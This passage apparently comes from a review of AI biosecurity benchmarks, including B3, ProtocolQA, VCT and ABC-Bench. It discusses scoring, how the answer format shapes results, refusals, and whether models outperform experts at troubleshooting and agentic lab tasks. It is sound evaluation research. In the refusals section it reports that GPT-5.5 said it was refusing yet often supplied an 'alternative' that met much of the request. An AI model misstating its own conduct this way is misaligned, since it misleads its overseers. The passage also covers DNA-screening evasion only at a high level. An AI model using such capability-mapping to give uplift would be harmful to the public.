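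Finally, the researchers converted the percentages into letter grades. The model got a B+ overall at the cautious threshold and an A− at the tolerant one, and they concluded that it posed a relatively low biosecurity risk. These grades are generous, because even at the cautious threshold, a model gets an A for danger if fewer than 20 percent of its answers exceed it. A percentage is also a poor guide to what a patient attacker could gain. The 124 answers that the risk score flagged would be much more worrying if they covered one complete route than if they were scattered over many.

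In an overview for an expert group on biological tests, NTI (2026) distinguishes what an evaluation examines from what its findings can establish, and states that no evaluation of this kind directly measures biological risk. That distinction applies to the experts' ratings here, which are decent evidence about the quality of the model's answers. Grading risk also requires assumptions about who would use those answers and what else that person could do.

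Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The 124 flagged answers make up 10.1 percent of the total, which implies about 1,230 answers, but the set has only 1,010 prompts, so the analysis presumably counts some prompts more than once. A looser criterion for concern gives 47.6 percent overall but more than 75 percent in every category, which is impossible if the overall and category figures use the same definition. The broad pattern of accurate but incomplete answers doesn't depend on these figures.

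### Questions in place of actions

Because every task in the schema becomes a question, the test never requires a model to carry out a task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes "real uplift", meaning better performance in laboratory work, from uplift in knowledge. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the uplift from information as large and saturated, but the uplift for a whole operation as low and uncertain. B3 can add evidence only about uplift from information. Its completeness rating comes closest to measuring execution. Experts judge whether an answer has enough detail for someone to do the task, but nobody tests these predictions.

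Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts do not cover AI agents or models connected to automated laboratories. The results may therefore understate the risk, since an agent that gets an incomplete answer can look for the missing step. An ordinary user can do the same by asking a follow-up question.

Planning can be lost in the same way. One task in the schema is to choose how to find staff, which involves weighing several options, but its sample query is a factual question about scientists' pay. As with WMDP, good answers to separate questions don't show that a model could combine them, so evaluators need to look at whole plans. Nemesys Insights, one of the two firms that hold the framework's copyright, later worked on a marking scheme for whole plans, used in a small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, with 14 weighted indicators across the stages of a plan.

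Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026), who promote a rival framework in *BioVeil MATRIX*, criticise this one as "primarily task-centric" and say it has no explicit scale for how far a model's help escalates. The criticism is only partly fair. The completeness scale distinguishes a vague answer from one that somebody could follow, but it applies to one answer at a time, so it cannot show a model moving from general discussion to a detailed plan over a conversation.

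### General skills and what the schema leaves out

Some steps are missing because they are not specific to biology. The experts were told to leave out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism, and the researchers later removed queries on matters such as secret communication. These omissions are in tension with the researchers' criticism that other tests neglect the non-biological side of an attack. After the cuts, operational security had 7.3 queries per task, compared with an average of 11.6, possibly in part because the researchers had removed general queries about secrecy.

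The researchers kept the removed queries for possible use in other tests. A good argument for this is that advice on secret communication is relevant to many crimes, so evaluators need to test a model's ability to give it only once. But anyone judging the biological threat then has to combine B3's results with those of the other tests. If a model were excellent at general planning and secrecy, its B3 score would not reflect that, even though an attacker would benefit.

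The cuts were also meant to reduce what Ackerman and colleagues call multicollinearity, a statistical term for measurements that rise and fall together so closely that nobody can separate their effects. In a test like B3, one skill, such as summarising technical literature, might drive success on many queries in different categories. The test would then largely measure that skill, even though it appeared to measure nine parts of an attack.

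The trial's results are consistent with this explanation. In the seven largest categories, the share of answers that reached 6 for accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 89.9 percent. The share that reached 6 on all three ratings varied more, from 16.0 percent for weaponisation to zero for operational security. However, the published percentages suggest that operational security had only about 29 answers. If the true rate were 10 percent, a sample of that size would still show zero about one time in twenty, which is not very surprising with nine categories to compare.

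Because the scores are similar, Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the developer should strengthen its safeguards across the board instead of concentrating on particular categories. This is reasonable advice whatever the cause of the similarity. But the scores don't show whether the model has separate knowledge of every stage or one general skill that it applies to all of them. This would matter if a developer planned to remove knowledge of a single stage, because a general skill might let the model work around the gap. Evaluators could test many models to see whether the category scores rise and fall together. They could also vary the skill within a category, for example by asking a model to recall a fact about a procedure and then to work out why the same procedure had failed.

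## Troubleshooting tests in the laboratory sciences

B3 covers every part of an attack, but some tests focus on a single skill. ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measure how well a model can work out what is wrong with an experiment. They draw on protocols, the written procedures that give the steps, materials and settings for laboratory work.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how tests of scientific AI have moved from knowledge to written procedures, and then to work that a model carries out itself. It puts BioLP-bench and LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, in the middle group. These tests require more than recalling facts, but they don't require the model to run an experiment.

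### Why test designers chose troubleshooting

The argument for testing troubleshooting is that novices lack practical knowledge more than facts. Many of the facts an attacker would need are already in textbooks and papers, but reading them doesn't make someone competent in a laboratory. A paper usually describes the version of an experiment that worked, with much less detail on how the experiment can go wrong, what each failure looks like and which cause to check first. If this tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model that can troubleshoot like an experienced colleague is more worrying than one that can recite the paper, and a factual test such as WMDP would not distinguish the two.

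Troubleshooting questions are also fairly easy to write and mark, because someone who plants an error in a working protocol knows the right answer in advance.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, find this reasoning persuasive up to a point. They consider VCT much more informative about real risks than WMDP or LAB-Bench, partly because it is designed to test tacit knowledge. They think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz.

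### How the three tests work

FutureHouse, a research organisation, released LAB-Bench in 2024 to test how well models could assist with biology research. For the ProtocolQA questions, FutureHouse took a published protocol, changed or removed a step, and described the result of following the altered version. The model must choose the correction from a list. In a baking version, the recipe might say to dissolve the yeast in boiling water. The question would describe dough that did not rise and list several changes, of which only using cooler water would help.

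BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, also plants a mistake in a protocol, but the model has to find it without a list of answers to choose from. The protocols contain harmless changes too, so noticing something unusual isn't enough. The baking recipe might also include an instruction to stir anticlockwise, and the model would have to recognise that this makes no difference. The test covers 11 common laboratory techniques, and another AI model marks the answers.

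SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed VCT, which appeared in 2025. Its questions are practical problems from virologists' own work, often with an image, and are intended to have answers that people can't find on the internet. A similar question about baking might show a photograph of a sliced loaf with a dense layer at the bottom and ask which statements about the cause are true.

| | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench | VCT |
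|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Error planted in a published protocol | Error planted in a protocol, among harmless changes | Practical problem from a virologist |
| Does the model see a failed result? | Yes, in words | No | Often, in words or an image |
| Answer | Choose from a list | Write an answer | Choose from a list, sometimes with several correct statements |
| Expert score | 79% | 38% | 22% |

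The test sizes are not entirely clear. OpenAI used 108 ProtocolQA questions, but the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* counts 82. That report also uses the 101 VCT questions that need no image, while OpenAI uses a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. For BioLP-bench, the margins of error in the Meta results suggest several hundred scored answers. But the questions cover only 11 techniques, so many of them must resemble each other, and the test probably provides less independent evidence than that number suggests.

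Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that ProtocolQA was very difficult for models when it came out. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that scores then more than doubled. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 81 percent on ProtocolQA, slightly above the experts, and 36 percent on BioLP-bench, slightly below them.

o1-preview scored close to the human baseline on both tests, and both the model and the experts scored much lower on BioLP-bench. Its scores therefore don't show that it was twice as good at ProtocolQA. The baselines aren't fully comparable either, because graduate students took BioLP-bench and scientists with doctorates took ProtocolQA.

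In BioLP-bench, the model proofreads a protocol before anything has failed, so the benchmark is not quite a troubleshooting test in the usual sense. Proofreading could help someone before they start work, but ProtocolQA and VCT are closer to what a person needs after an experiment has gone wrong.

### What the answer format changes

OpenAI rewrote its 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers, then gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42 percent, and the group's consensus score was 54 percent.

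This is far below the 79 percent that experts scored on the multiple-choice version. Lucky guesses explain only a little of the difference. If every question had four options and the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't know, a score of 79 percent would mean they knew 72 percent of the answers. The scores come from different groups of people, and one is a median while the other is an average, but the remaining gap is so large that seeing the options probably helped a great deal.

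A list of options changes the task, because the scientist only has to check whether each suggestion would explain the result, rather than think of the right one first. Someone looking at a flat loaf may never think about the water temperature, but would probably recognise it as the cause if a list mentioned it.

The format also affects whether models outscore people. OpenAI's o1-preview slightly beat experts at multiple choice, but every model in the company's August 2025 comparison, including the newer o3, scored below the median scientist on the written version. A developer that used only the multiple-choice version could have reported that its models had caught up with experts.

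The written version is closer to real use, since a novice with a failed experiment has no list that is sure to contain the answer. But it's harder to mark fairly, because a real failure can have several plausible causes, and a marker who expects the planted error may reject a sensible alternative. This may be one reason the scientists scored so low.

VCT scores are similarly hard to interpret. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* uses a version in which several statements can be correct and the model has to identify them all. Meta's private test of laboratory knowledge, the BioKnowledge Proxy, suggests how much harder this format is. Four models scored between 69.5 and 76.5 percent on 200 questions with one correct answer, but only between 28.7 and 42.2 percent on 100 questions with several correct answers. The questions were different, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

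The drop can be so large because errors on individual statements compound. If a person must judge all five statements in a question correctly to earn the mark, and is right about each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of earning it is *p*⁵. Someone who is right about 74 percent of the statements would score about 22 percent, and someone who is right about 84 percent would score about 42 percent. Under such marking, a person could score 22 percent and still know quite a lot of virology, and a model with nearly double the experts' score might be only 10 points better on individual statements.

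OpenAI reports an average human score of 40 percent on its 350 virology questions, compared with the 22 percent above. An easier format could explain the higher score, though the questions may also differ. A claim that a model "outperforms virologists" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the virologists took.

### Can a written question test tacit knowledge?

The best argument that written questions can test tacit knowledge starts from the fact that not all of it is physical skill. Some of it is unwritten only because nobody had a reason to publish it, such as which of five possible faults is the most common or which warning sign an experienced person would ignore. An expert can write questions about this knowledge when asked. Ho and Berg distinguish it from "somatic" tacit knowledge, which is physical skill learned by doing. They point out that virologists don't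 seem to treat somatic knowledge as much more important than other obstacles to making a weapon.

VCT provides some evidence that such questions go beyond published facts. Expert virologists with internet access scored only 22.1 percent on average on questions in their own sub-areas. A model that outscores these experts may well give a novice help that the web does not.

Scores on different tests also suggest that troubleshooting questions measure something other than factual recall. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same on WMDP's biology questions, which test factual knowledge, but gpt-oss-120b did much better on two troubleshooting tests, BioLP-bench (25.0 percent against 15.9) and the text-only VCT questions (40.7 against 27.3).

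That difference may come from better reasoning rather than tacit knowledge. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at a high reasoning setting, which Llama 4 Maverick doesn't have. A model could deduce that boiling water kills yeast without knowing anything that only bakers know. This distinction hardly matters for uplift, since the user gets the right advice either way, but it matters more for the claim that the tests measure tacit knowledge.

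Opponents also have a strong argument, which is that a person may know that an uneven hand ruins a procedure and still have an uneven hand. No written answer can show whether a model's advice would correct this, and Ho and Berg accept that multiple-choice tests generally don't cover it. They conclude that physical trials, such as the randomised laboratory trial with novices mentioned earlier, are needed to settle the matter.

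Another objection is that the question writer has already done much of the skilled work. To describe a failed experiment, an expert has to notice what is abnormal and leave out what is irrelevant, so the model doesn't have to. VCT's images reduce this problem because the model has to interpret them, but an expert still chose each image and decided it was worth asking about. The text-only questions don't have this advantage.

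The low expert scores could also mean that some of the questions are flawed. If most specialists fail to give the expected answer, that answer may reflect the habits of one laboratory instead of reliable know-how. Strict marking probably accounts for some of the low scores, but it would be useful to know how often the experts thought the official answer was wrong.

On balance, these tests are good evidence of whether a model can give the advice a knowledgeable colleague could give over the phone, so sceptics who think tacit knowledge in general is the main barrier should take high scores seriously.

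### Scores in 2026

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, from May 2026, gives results for four openly available models on BioLP-bench, VCT, and two other tests from SecureBio. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) measures practical knowledge about working with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a high priority. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 troubleshooting questions about molecular biology more generally. The figures are percentages with 95 percent confidence intervals.

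| | BioLP-bench | VCT (text only) | HPCT | MBCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 22.0 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0 ± 3.1 | 40.7 ± 8.3 | 48.1 ± 8.8 | 47.4 ± 6.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 ± 2.6 | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 41.8 ± 6.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.5 ± 2.3 | 25.7 ± 8.0 | 33.2 ± 8.7 | 38.5 ± 6.8 |
| CWM | 17.7 ± 2.7 | 23.8 ± 6.2 | 31.2 ± 7.8 | 32.7 ± 5.8 |

The strongest of these models scored well above the experts on all three SecureBio tests, but all four scored well below the 38 percent that people achieved on BioLP-bench. All four also scored below experts on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA. gpt-oss-120b therefore outperforms experts on some troubleshooting tests but not on others. BioLP-bench differs from the SecureBio tests in both its task and its answer format, and either could explain the different results.

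A model that beats the experts can still give unreliable advice. On the text-only VCT questions, gpt-oss-120b failed to give the full correct answer about 60% of the time. A novice who couldn't tell good advice from bad might waste weeks on a wrong diagnosis, while someone with more experience could discard the worst suggestions.

The three SecureBio tests help separate skill from subject because they come from the same organisation and mostly cover practical laboratory problems. The four models rank in the same order on all three. gpt-oss-120b scores above the experts by 14 points on general molecular biology, 17 on human pathogens and 19 on virology, while CWM roughly equals the experts on each test. Given the wide margins of error, no model is clearly better or worse at pathogens than at ordinary biology. This is consistent with the models applying a general ability to each subject, but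 it could also reflect how well they handle this type of question.

### Newer tests with more realistic problems

Ho and Berg criticise ProtocolQA because its errors are artificial and may not resemble the mistakes people make. They also note that an attacker could look up the correct published protocol. Novices often make mistakes while following a correct protocol, so comparing theirs with the original would not help them.

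OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench addresses both criticisms. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves, and substantially altered any that came from a publication. For each protocol, they wrote three questions, 156 in total, in which someone makes a realistic mistake, such as mixing a sample badly. The questions require short written answers. Twelve other experts took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4 percent. As of August 2025, every model OpenAI had tested scored below that.

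LABBench2, the 2026 successor to LAB-Bench, keeps the planted errors but makes them harder to find. Its 125 ProtocolQA2 questions use longer and more complex protocols, some of them unpublished, and in some cases the model must find the error in a full PDF. The question writers had to choose errors that would clearly ruin the result. Because models tend to suggest many changes, the instructions ask for a single important error. This stops a model from scoring by listing every possibility, though such a list might be useful to a novice.

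Across the groups of tasks that LAB-Bench and LABBench2 share, each model's accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to written answers and more realistic settings, such as having to find information in files. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA better isolates the effect of the answer format because it changed little else.

Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* from changes that scientists had made to published protocols. They compared the published versions with ones adapted on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work, and turned the differences into 149 tasks from 96 protocols. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each task. The model gets the published protocol, a question phrased as a scientist might ask it, and internet access.

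A marking scheme lists what a good answer should contain. Another model gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and each item has a weight for its importance. The score is

*S* = Σ*wᵢcᵢ* / (2Σ*wᵢ*),

where *cᵢ* is the points for item *i* and *wᵢ* its weight. An answer that fully covers an item with weight 3 but misses one with weight 1 scores 75 percent. Unlike a multiple-choice mark, this gives credit for a partly useful answer.

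Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 percent, and the eight other models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested, marked all the answers. When Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 mark 20 of the tasks again, its own score rose from 55.0 to 65.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 46.5 to 51.3. Claude Opus 5 came first with either marker, so its top rank seems sound, but the exact percentages depend on which model marks the answers. There is no human baseline, so it isn't clear whether a working scientist would score above or below 59.2 percent.

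BenchBench-Protocol also classifies its tasks by skill. Only 29 are mainly about troubleshooting, while 38 require the model to check a plan and 35 to interpret a result. Performance varied strongly between these kinds of task. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did relatively well when reasoning from evidence to a conclusion, but worse when they needed tacit knowledge or a sense of which explanation an expert would consider most likely. The researchers suggest that this may explain weaker results on troubleshooting and on adapting procedures.

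Models struggled with the written tasks that depend on expert intuition, which suggests that written tasks can test more than book knowledge. This is useful evidence in the dispute about tacit knowledge, but it comes from an informal analysis of failures, and the researchers used a model to label the tasks.

For this kind of work, dividing the scores by skill seems to reveal more than dividing them by subject. Claude Opus 5's averages on the six largest subject areas ranged only from 56.1 to 64.0 percent, and the models differed more in overall score than in which subjects they handled well.

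*LifeSciBench* argues that even LABBench2 doesn't thoroughly test expert judgement, because research decisions also involve weighing imperfect evidence and justifying the next step. *BioProBench* aims for scale instead, with more than 550,000 questions based on 27,000 protocols. Adding questions reduces random error but doesn't make an artificial problem more realistic.

### What a troubleshooting score leaves out

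A troubleshooting test doesn't show where in an attack the skill would help. A high score could come mainly from experiments that have no counterpart in making a weapon, or from the step where people usually fail. ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and BenchBench-Protocol use ordinary laboratory work and don't link it to stages of an attack.

VCT is different because its designers restricted it to virology. This makes it more relevant to biological weapons than a general test, but not a pure test of skill, because a model could do badly either by reasoning poorly or by knowing little about viruses. The restriction also indirectly gives more weight to some stages of an attack, since problems with virology experiments are most likely to arise while someone is producing or testing a virus.

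All of these tests except BioLP-bench usually start after somebody has noticed a problem and described it well. A novice may miss the problem or describe it poorly. Some failures are invisible until a later step, and a novice who skipped a routine check might believe that everything had worked. Others are obvious but hard to describe. An experienced baker would report that the dough rose and then collapsed in the oven, while a novice might say only that the bread was bad. A model that could diagnose the problem from the first description might have little chance with the second.

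A good model could make up for this by asking questions, but most of these tests allow only one answer. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that real use almost always involves several exchanges, and that models might do better if they could ask for clarification. The scores may therefore overestimate the help a novice would get from a single vague question and underestimate the help available from a longer conversation.

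How much a user gains from a model's best answers also depends on the user's expertise. Counting only the best of ten attempts at each BenchBench-Protocol task raised Claude Opus 5's score from 59.2 to 75.3 percent. An expert could sometimes tell which answer was best, but a novice would often have to guess.

Steps outside the laboratory can also go wrong, but a test about failed experiments doesn't cover them. The Bacterial Biothreat Schema includes some of these steps, such as target selection and recruitment.

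A test can cover troubleshooting at several attack stages. For Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy, experts identified laboratory work relevant to acquiring, producing and later processing dangerous agents, then wrote questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting using less harmful substitutes. But the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives the results only by answer format, so readers can't tell whether a model was better at solving problems with acquisition or with production.

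## ABC-Bench, agent tasks placed along a pathway

The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), which comes mainly from SecureBio, requires an AI agent to carry out tasks itself with software tools, whereas troubleshooting tests score a model's advice. Its designers also chose the tasks by their place in an attack pathway, so the benchmark divides capability by both attack stage and skill.

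*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles for tests of this kind. One is that the tasks should cover diverse capabilities. Another is that they should correspond to steps in a single pathway to harm, so that evaluators can use the scores together to estimate whether a model could complete the whole pathway.

A large benchmark could divide its tests by both step and skill by testing several skills at every step. ABC-Bench has only three tasks, and each covers a different step and requires a different mix of skills. When models do worse on one task than another, the cause could be the step or the skills involved.

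### Tasks, tools and scoring

Companies that make DNA to order can only produce pieces up to a certain length, so a researcher who wants a long sequence has to order it in parts. In the Fragment Design task, the agent receives a sequence and designs parts that will join up correctly. The dual-use Screening Evasion task concerns the checks these companies run on orders, and Liu and colleagues have withheld its instructions. In the Liquid Handling Robot task, the agent writes code for a machine that measures and mixes small volumes of liquid, so that it can join pieces of DNA.

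The agent can write and run code in every task. For the robot task, it also has web search and a robot simulator, so it can test its code and use any error messages to correct it before submitting an answer. Another program then checks the answer against a list of requirements, such as whether the robot would use the right volumes, and gives partial credit for each one met.

This automatic scoring avoids a problem with BenchBench-Protocol, where a model's score depended on which other model marked the answers. But it favours tasks whose answers a program can check. The three tasks draw on different biology, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can largely complete all of them by writing code. They consider this the most important limit on what the benchmark covers.

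### Models and experts

Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. For a human baseline, they recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology work, and at least two years of Python programming. The experts had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. They spent 175 hours in total.

| Task | Experts | Mean expert score | Models with a usable score | Range of model scores |
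|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 8 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.39–0.78 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.51–1.00 |

Liu and colleagues report that every tested model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For Screening Evasion, this can only apply to the four models that answered enough of the task to get a usable score.

Beating the median expert also took only a very low score. The paper gives each model's percentile among the experts, from which the experts' scores can be estimated. On Fragment Design, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and beat seven of the twelve experts, while Qwen3.5 scored 0.76 and beat eleven, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. The twelfth matched Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score. These five scores add up to about 4, which already accounts for the twelve experts' average of 0.33, so the other seven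 must have scored almost nothing. By the same calculation, seven of the thirteen experts on Screening Evasion averaged below 0.05.

It's unlikely that most of these biologists knew almost nothing about designing DNA fragments. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in both the biology and the programming of the biologists' scripts, even after correcting simple slips such as wrong indentation. They point out that an expert would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand instead of writing a script. The experts' instructions also gave more hints about the method but required a script that would work on any sequence, whereas the agents submitted the finished fragments.

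A related SecureBio test suggests how much the choice of tools matters. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could use specialised biological AI tools to design proteins. Human experts who ran one of these tools averaged 0.86, level with the best model. Those with the preferred hands-on experience averaged 0.94, and the others averaged 0.72. The tasks differ from ABC-Bench's, so these results don't show what biologists would score on ABC-Bench with familiar software, but the gap between models and experts would probably be smaller.

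The ABC-Bench baseline is therefore decent evidence that models can outperform many biologists at writing code for biology, but weaker evidence that they understand the biology better. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* also identifies coding as the area where the experts most consistently fell behind.

### Refusals

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, and Claude Opus 4 refused 90 percent. The robot task prompted almost no refusals. The benchmark therefore provides the least evidence about the step where a capable model would be most worrying.

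Refusals also affect Fragment Design, because Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of the averages. Counting them as zero gives very different results:

| Model | Attempts refused | Score on the rest | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 |

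The score that counts refusals as zero is closer to what a user would get from the released model by asking only once. The score that excludes refusals is a better estimate of ability, but it could be too high if the model tended to refuse harder versions of a task, or too low if it tended to refuse easier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score is based on fewer than half of its attempts.

Refusals can also be hard to identify. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's external content filter switched off. The model fully or partly refused 23 percent of the Screening Evasion attempts, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. On ABLE's planning task, it said it was refusing in every run, then often described an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. Leaving out such attempts discards evidence of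 what the model can do. Reporting scores both with and without them, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench, is better than reporting either alone. If a model refuses everything, though, evaluators need a version without the safeguards.

### Do models struggle when there is no published method?

Liu and colleagues attribute the lower Screening Evasion scores to the skill the task requires. Researchers have published methods for designing fragments and instructions for programming the robot, but no method for the screening task. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can apply established methods at an expert level but are weaker at solving new problems creatively.

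If this is right, it would apply beyond these three steps. Models would struggle at any stage where an attacker had no published method to follow, and would improve as soon as somebody published one. A defender could then learn something about untested steps by checking whether methods for them have been published.

The scores fit this explanation. The four models with usable results on every task averaged 0.85 on Fragment Design, 0.70 on the robot task and about 0.55 on Screening Evasion. None of them scored higher on Screening Evasion than on either of the other two tasks.

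But only one of the three tasks, Screening Evasion, lacks a published method. It is also scored on requirements similar to Fragment Design's, plus others, so models might score lower on it even if the additional work needed no creativity. The experts' scores don't follow the same pattern. They averaged 0.20 on the well-documented robot task, slightly less than on Screening Evasion, probably because many of them had trouble with the code. A low score on a task can therefore result from lacking a skill other than creativity.

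Other tests provide some support. The two best models in ABLE scored perfectly at finding a known protein structure and choosing suitable tools, but averaged at most 0.30 at developing a design strategy. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models at RAND, a research organisation. Many scored around 80 percent at naming a tool for a given function. All did worse when the tool had to suit a particular research scenario, including models that refused almost nothing.

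These harder tasks mostly required models to combine biological knowledge with a choice of tool or strategy, and did not require a new method. The models' weakness may therefore be better described as difficulty combining knowledge than as a lack of creativity. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on three tasks and needs testing. Evaluators could write several versions of the same step, some with a published method and some without, while keeping the coding and the number of requirements the same.

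### Running the code on a real robot

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's robot code would work in a laboratory. In June 2025, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial kit that joins pieces of DNA, webcam photographs of the robot, and a list of where the materials were. The model had to work out the volumes and write the code. The experiment used the harmless test material supplied with the kit.

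A human assistant tried to load the code. Whenever the software reported an error, the assistant passed the message to the model and asked for a correction. The model consistently got it right on the next attempt. Once the code loaded, it ran without changes. The researchers did this three times, and sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the DNA correctly each time.

Three successes are encouraging but leave a lot of uncertainty about the model's success rate. A model that succeeded 37 percent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding three times in a row.

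The success rate was nevertheless higher than in the simulated tests. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the model did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, even though it could. On the real robot, the assistant kept returning error messages until the code loaded.

Suppose a model's first draft works 50 percent of the time, and the model can fix 80 percent of its faulty drafts when it sees the error message. If it runs each draft and corrects it once before submitting, its success rate rises from 50 to 90 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), even though it is no better at writing or correcting code. A score for agentic execution therefore partly measures whether the agent checks its work.

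The assistant also didn't need much biology to copy error messages and ask for another attempt. A novice with a robot could do the same, so a low score in simulation may understate what a novice and a model could achieve together. This matters for interpreting old scores, but less for the best recent models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in simulation on every run.

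Error messages reveal only some kinds of mistake. Most of the errors in these runs concerned the exact names of laboratory equipment or the commands for a moving part. If the code had specified a wrong but possible volume, the robot might have run without an error message, and the mistake would have shown up only when the assembly failed. The runs don't show whether the model could have diagnosed that failure, which is closer to the skill that VCT tests.

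The robot also reduces the need for hands-on skills, which earlier biology benchmarks did not measure, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* points out. People still had to prepare the materials, load the machine and do the laboratory work that followed.

### From one step to the next

Cai, who helped develop ABC-Bench, calls its contents "one-off bio tasks". An agent never has to use its answer to one task in the next. The robot task starts with correct pieces of DNA in known positions, so a bad design in the Fragment Design task can't make it fail. The agent also doesn't have to notice that pieces are missing or that it should redesign them.

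The published scores can't be multiplied to estimate success on the whole pathway, because they include partial credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's three averages multiply to 0.73, but it wouldn't necessarily complete all three steps 73 percent of the time. An average of 0.90 could mean that nine attempts in ten were perfect, or that every attempt had a small fault that would ruin the result. In ABLE, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.86 on generating new protein designs, but only 40 percent of its attempts were perfect.

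Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues dealt with this by reporting how often each model got a perfect score. ABLE divides one design workflow into eight steps, and the agent receives the correct answers from earlier steps whenever it needs them. The researchers propose multiplying the eight success rates to estimate success on the whole workflow. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score every time on four of the steps, so only its success rates on the other four affect the result:

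0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027,

or about 3 percent. Yet the paper also credits this model with "workflow success", because it got a perfect score on every step at least once in ten attempts. Someone who read only that label could think the model was far more reliable than it is.

The 3 percent estimate could be too high, since an agent working alone would sometimes carry a mistake forward or spend a long time on a bad approach. It could also be too low, since an imperfect answer may be good enough for the next step, and an agent could return to an earlier step after a failure. Multiplication also assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at another more likely. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that ABLE is "not a true end-to-end test".

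Evaluators could measure the hand-over directly by giving an agent each task twice, once with the correct input and once with its own earlier output. The difference between the two results would show how much its mistakes accumulate. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) recommends testing agents and biological tools together on workflows with several steps, because some risks arise only when the components interact. In cybersecurity, some tests already let an agent attempt a whole attack on a simulated network.

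### Who does the rest of the work

Liu and colleagues describe a longer chain that starts with choosing what to make and obtaining initial material, then continues with ordering DNA and automating the laboratory work. ABC-Bench has tasks for the last two steps. They also list abilities it does not test, including buying materials and analysing data to check that the product is correct.

The instructions for each task assume that somebody has already done the steps it leaves out. For Fragment Design, that person has chosen the sequence. For the robot task, they have bought the robot and the kit, measured the DNA and set everything up. Afterwards, they need to judge whether the result is good enough to continue. An experienced biologist might find these steps easy, while a novice might never reach the point where the agent could help.

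SecureBio calls the benchmark's coverage a "narrow slice" of what someone would need to acquire and use a dangerous pathogen, and says the results do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing a biological weapon. This is a fair reading, because high scores show that a few technical steps are probably no longer much of an obstacle to someone who can handle the others, but don't measure how many people can.

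### DRYLAB-Bench, many problems at one step

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, published October 2026) covers less of the pathway in more depth. It derives eight categories of harm from policy documents, including the Biological Weapons Convention and World Health Organization guidance, and includes 30 scenarios across these categories. All the scenarios concern the same step, in which an agent chooses small changes to a protein on a computer.

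The categories are neither stages nor skills. They let evaluators compare a model's performance across different kinds of harm, whereas ABC-Bench compares different steps.

Wang and colleagues kept a scenario only if earlier laboratory studies had measured the effects of many possible changes. This let them score the agents' choices against real measurements, without making anything dangerous or relying on another AI model's opinion. But it also meant that the available data partly determined what the test covered. One category has a single scenario and two others have two each, so a low score in those categories is weak evidence about that kind of harm in general.

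Because every scenario uses the same step, the benchmark is better suited to studying feedback. Agents first propose changes without help, then consult biological prediction tools and revise their choices over up to four rounds. Across 15 models, the average score rose from 0.36 to 0.48 standard deviations above the average change in the laboratory data. Wang and colleagues also tried letting models revise without tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the effect of the tools from that of extra attempts.

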